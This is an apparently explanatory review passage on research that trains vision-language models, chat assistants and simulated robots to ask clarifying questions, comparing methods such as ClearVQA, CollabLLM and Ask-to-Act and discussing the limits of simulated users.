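The simplest remedy is to train models on ambiguous questions paired with good clarification requests. Such examples are hard to collect because somebody has to know what the person meant. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) started with clear questions about pictures, with known answers, and had GPT-4 make them vague, for example by removing a descriptive clause. GPT-4 also wrote a suitable clarification request for each one. The resulting benchmark, ClearVQA, covers unclear references, unclear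 intentions and misspelled words. Twelve volunteers removed unrealistic questions from the test set.

The researchers fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 on the training examples, mixed with clear questions and direct answers. They then used preference training to teach the models to favor a clarification request over a direct answer when a question was vague, and the right answer over an unnecessary question when it was clear. They produced the unnecessary questions by making the model start its reply with "Are you referring to".

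On the vague questions, the larger model's accuracy score rose from 31.9 to 37.9. It scored only 31.6 when it had to answer without asking anything, so the gain came from its clarifying questions and not from extra training on images. The model usually made restricted offers, such as asking whether the user wanted to know which city a woman was sitting in. GPT-4 played the user and could answer only "yes" or "no". After a "no", the trained models seldom asked a truly new question. That does little harm when there are two mugs, but with five the robot would have to keep asking questions to narrow them down.

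In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) train one part of their system to decide whether to ask a clarifying question and another to write it. The system is asked about pictures, but the answers depend on facts outside them, such as which country a driver is in when the question is whether they may use the left lane. To teach the first part when to ask, they make two variants of each unclear question, one with the missing fact added, so the model can answer at once, and one with an irrelevant fact added, so it still needs to ask. This makes it harder for the model to learn a shortcut such as treating every longer question as clear.

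They trained the second part by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from the rewards they receive. A question earned a reward if it was short, targeted the kind of fact that was missing and resembled a question that a person had approved. It also earned one if the reply to it changed the system's answer. This last reward is a rough guide to whether the question helped, since the new answer might be wrong too.

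With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full system correctly answered 35% of a mix of clear and vague ClearVQA questions, up from 8% without training. Even when the researchers told the system which questions needed clarification, it reached only 42%. The remaining errors must come from poor clarifying questions, poor use of the replies or trouble answering at all. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar limit in conversations without pictures, where fine-tuning quickly taught models when to clarify but improved their final answers much less.

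### Rewarding how the conversation turns out

Another remedy is to judge a reply by what it leads to. In Zhang and colleagues' method, raters answer the model's clarifying question, see its next reply, and only then state a preference. The researchers simulated the raters, one for each possible meaning of the user's original question.

Suppose ten people say "take that mug", and five want the blue one and five want the striped one. Taking the blue mug satisfies five people. Asking "which one?" and using the answers can satisfy all ten, so asking is better. If all ten want the blue mug, acting and asking do equally well, and the method breaks the tie in favour of acting.

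Compared with ordinary preference training, this method improved three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters by 4% to 5% on a measure of how well their answers covered what different people meant. Accuracy in deciding whether to ask also rose by about 3%. But the method penalizes questions very little. Even if 99 out of 100 people want the blue mug, asking still scores higher than assuming, provided that the robot makes no mistakes with the answers, so a robot trained this way could annoy 99 people with an unnecessary question to help one.

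In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) look further ahead by having a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply during training. The reward combines how well the result meets the user's goal, a penalty for the amount of text, and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way to help with documents, code and maths. In simulated conversations, its accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. Only prompting the original model to ask questions raised it to 12.5%.

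On the document task, rewards that accounted for later turns worked better than rewards based only on the immediate reply. This supports the explanation that judging one reply at a time discourages useful questions. The interactivity rating complicates this, though, because a model might earn it by asking unhelpful questions.

The researchers also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. People took longest with the version that was only prompted to ask questions, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM had a milder version of this problem and sometimes asked people to repeat what they had already told it. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show when people would have stopped answering.

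### A robot that learns by asking

For a robot, the reward can also depend on whether it brings the right object. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated robot this way in a task called Ask-to-Act. A user might want a particular green cup but say only "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table". The robot has to explore the home, find the cups and ask about them. Its questions can cover an object's appearance, location or size, and another language model answers yes or no.

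The robot's model has only half a billion parameters. At each step it receives

reward = *r*₁(task completed) + *r*₂(subgoal reached) + *r*₃(useful question) − *r*₄(question over the limit) − *r*₅

Each term in brackets is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, and *r*₅ is a small penalty for taking time. A language model with full information about the home works out in advance which subgoals and questions would help. If there are four cups on one table, "Is it the red cup?" earns a reward, but "Is it on the table?" doesn't, because all four cups are there. By default, the limit on questions is the smallest number that can identify the object.

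The researchers tested the robot in new homes with familiar kinds of task, and then with new tasks that required more questions.

| Agent | Success in new homes | Success on new tasks | Questions asked for each one needed, in new homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with camera images, no training | 25% | 20% | 1.9 |
| Small model, imitating successful runs | 48% | 34% | 1.5 |
| Small model, rewarded for subgoals only | 35% | 17% | 3.8 |
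| Small model, full reward | 90% | 65% | 2.6 |

The small model never succeeded when it was rewarded only for completing the task, probably because it brought the right object by chance too rarely to learn anything. The separate reward for useful questions made the biggest difference, but it required a complete list of the objects, which is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

The successful robot asked far more questions than it needed to, so the penalty *r*₄, which plays the same role as *q* in the decision rule, was evidently too low. When the researchers raised the limit, the robot succeeded more often but also asked more. The average of 2.6 may reflect long runs of questions in a minority of attempts, since the robot's efficiency score was higher than it would be if every attempt had been equally wasteful.

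### Asking more or asking at the right time

All these methods increased the number of useful questions. Researchers also have to test a model on clear requests to find out whether it learned when to ask. Several of the studies did so, and this table shows how often the models in three of them asked a question. For the picture questions, the last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

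| Test | Model | Asked when unclear | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 10% |
| | GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| | CollabLLM 8B | 53% | 28% |
| ClearVQA pictures, tested by Jian and colleagues | GPT-4o, told to ask if necessary | 44% | 19% |
| | Trained LLaVA 13B | 54% | 4% |
| Pictures with missing facts, tested by Cao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38% | 19% |
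| | The same model, trained | 83% | 43% |
| ClearVQA pictures, tested by Cao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73% | 78% |
| | The same model, trained | 81% | 75% |

CollabLLM learned a little about when to ask, but it mostly asked more often. If 20 requests in 100 were unclear, it would ask about 33 questions, of which 11 would be necessary. The untrained Llama would ask 11, of which 3 would be necessary. In both cases, about a third of the questions would be necessary. The test was hard because CollabLLM had trained on coding and had never seen the task.

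The trained LLaVA did much better. At the same rate of unclear requests, nearly 80% of its clarifying questions would be necessary. Its preference training had penalized clarifying questions about clear requests, which probably helped. But GPT-4 had rewritten the vague questions and left the clear ones alone, so the model could have learned to recognize the rewriting. When Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to decline unanswerable questions about homes, a version that never saw the videos did just as well. On a test of 400 vague questions written by people, which included no clear questions, LLaVA asked for clarification 41% of the time, down from 54%.

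The model trained by Cao and colleagues lost most of its ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones when tested on ClearVQA, where it asked for clarification on about three-quarters of the clear questions. Its accuracy was 53%, and guessing would score 50%, so the result doesn't support their conclusion that it had learned general patterns for when to ask. However, ClearVQA contains a different kind of ambiguity from the training data, and a robot trained to ask about missing facts might need separate examples to learn to ask which of two similar mugs a person means.

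Every request in Ask-to-Act is ambiguous, so it doesn't test whether the robot can recognize when it doesn't need to ask. The robot might well ask which cup to bring even in a home with only one.

### Adding parts to an existing model

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and add software around it. KnowNo's threshold works this way, as does the predictor used in Rifts to determine when Llama should ask. *Plug-and-Play Clarifier* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces three such components for smart glasses and similar devices.

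In the text part, a language model lists the known and missing details of the request, ranks the missing ones and asks about the most important. It repeats this until nothing important is missing. If someone looks at a toy and asks "Is this a good gift?", the model might first ask who the gift is for.

The vision part finds the object the user mentioned and checks whether it is blurred, cut off, too small or too large in the picture. If so, it tells the user how to move the camera. This could help a blind user whose phone shows only half of a medicine label.

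The third part handles pointing. It estimates the depth of everything in the picture, draws a line from the base of the user's finger through its tip, and finds where the line meets a surface. It then crops the picture to show the hand and that spot, and gives the crop to a vision-language model.

| Part | What the test measured | Model | Without the part | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Judging whether a request is vague | Qwen2.5 7B | 24% | 53% |
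| | | Qwen2.5 72B | 54% | 65% |
| | | Llama 3.1 405B | 55% | 60% |
| Vision | Giving exactly the right camera instruction | Qwen2.5-VL | 35% | 47% |
| | | GPT-4o | 41% | 61% |
| Pointing | Answering about the right object | Qwen2.5-VL | 58% | 64% |
| | | GPT-4o | 65% | 69% |

The text part helped small models most, but 53% is weak for a judgement with two possible answers. The vision part gave the most useful improvement because it replaced a model's guess about direction with simple measurements of where the object was in the frame. All 500 pictures in that test had something wrong, so the result doesn't show how often the glasses would bother a user whose picture was fine.

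The gain from pointing was small, and the pointing component doesn't ask the user anything. If the depth estimate is wrong, as it often is for thin or shiny objects, the pointing line can pass through the object and end on whatever is behind it. The user then gets an answer about the wrong object, with no sign that the system was unsure. An obvious addition would be to ask the user which of the two nearest objects they meant.

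*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) turns a vague request into an offer based on the user's habits. The robot tracks which tasks people do themselves and which they hand over, and estimates how much lifting, walking or remembering each one takes. When a receptionist says "assist the student", the robot lists tasks that would fit and scores each one by multiplying its relevance to the situation by the estimated chance that the receptionist would want help with it. If the receptionist usually hands over tasks that involve walking, the robot offers to take the student to the washroom.

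The robot can also explain its offer, for example by saying that it saw the user in the laundry room two minutes ago. This helps with the problem of the robot that has secretly logged its owner's favourite mug, because once the robot mentions what it saw, the user can correct it and the observation can become part of their common ground.

### The trouble with simulated users

Training a model to ask clarifying questions can take thousands of conversations, so researchers usually have another language model play the user. This simulated user has a precise goal, keeps track of the conversation and answers the question. A real person might say "the one by the kettle" when two objects are by the kettle, or leave without answering.

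*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes language models that simulate users as predictable and cooperative, and notes that most projects that train assistants on simulated users rely on them anyway. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, while people were polite in 15%. Another model included nearly twice as many specific details per turn, such as names and order numbers, as real customers did. A real customer might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulated one tended to supply a full name, an email address and an order number. An assistant tested on such simulated customers rarely has to resolve an ambiguous reference.

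Simulated users who answer clearly can make questions look more useful than they are with real people. Suppose a robot has a 70% chance of guessing the right mug, and a simulated user's answer raises this to 95%. If choosing the wrong mug carries a penalty of 3 and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.5, the robot should ask, because the answer reduces the expected penalty by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. But if more than a third of real people's answers are missing or too vague to help, the average reduction falls below 0.5, and the robot does better to guess.

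Simulation can also make a method look worse. In tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4o made up a plausible reply from the picture, and that reply may not have matched the answer scored as correct.

Simulated users are more realistic if they can lose patience. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used a simulated user that could stop answering at any time. The assistant's task was to write instructions for an image generator. They started with a detailed description of a picture, removed some of the details and rewrote the rest as a short request. The simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of the missing details that the assistant recovered. Because the assistant might get only a few answers, it had to ask about the most important things first.

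They trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it with 76 people over 456 sessions. The participants wrote their own requests for pictures that matched a reference image and decided when to stop. With the trained model, their pictures were significantly closer to the reference than with the original model, and they answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time. So a model can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions. As in Ask-to-Act, though, every training request was missing something, and the participants had a definite picture to describe, whereas someone who would be happy with either mug has no definite answer to give.
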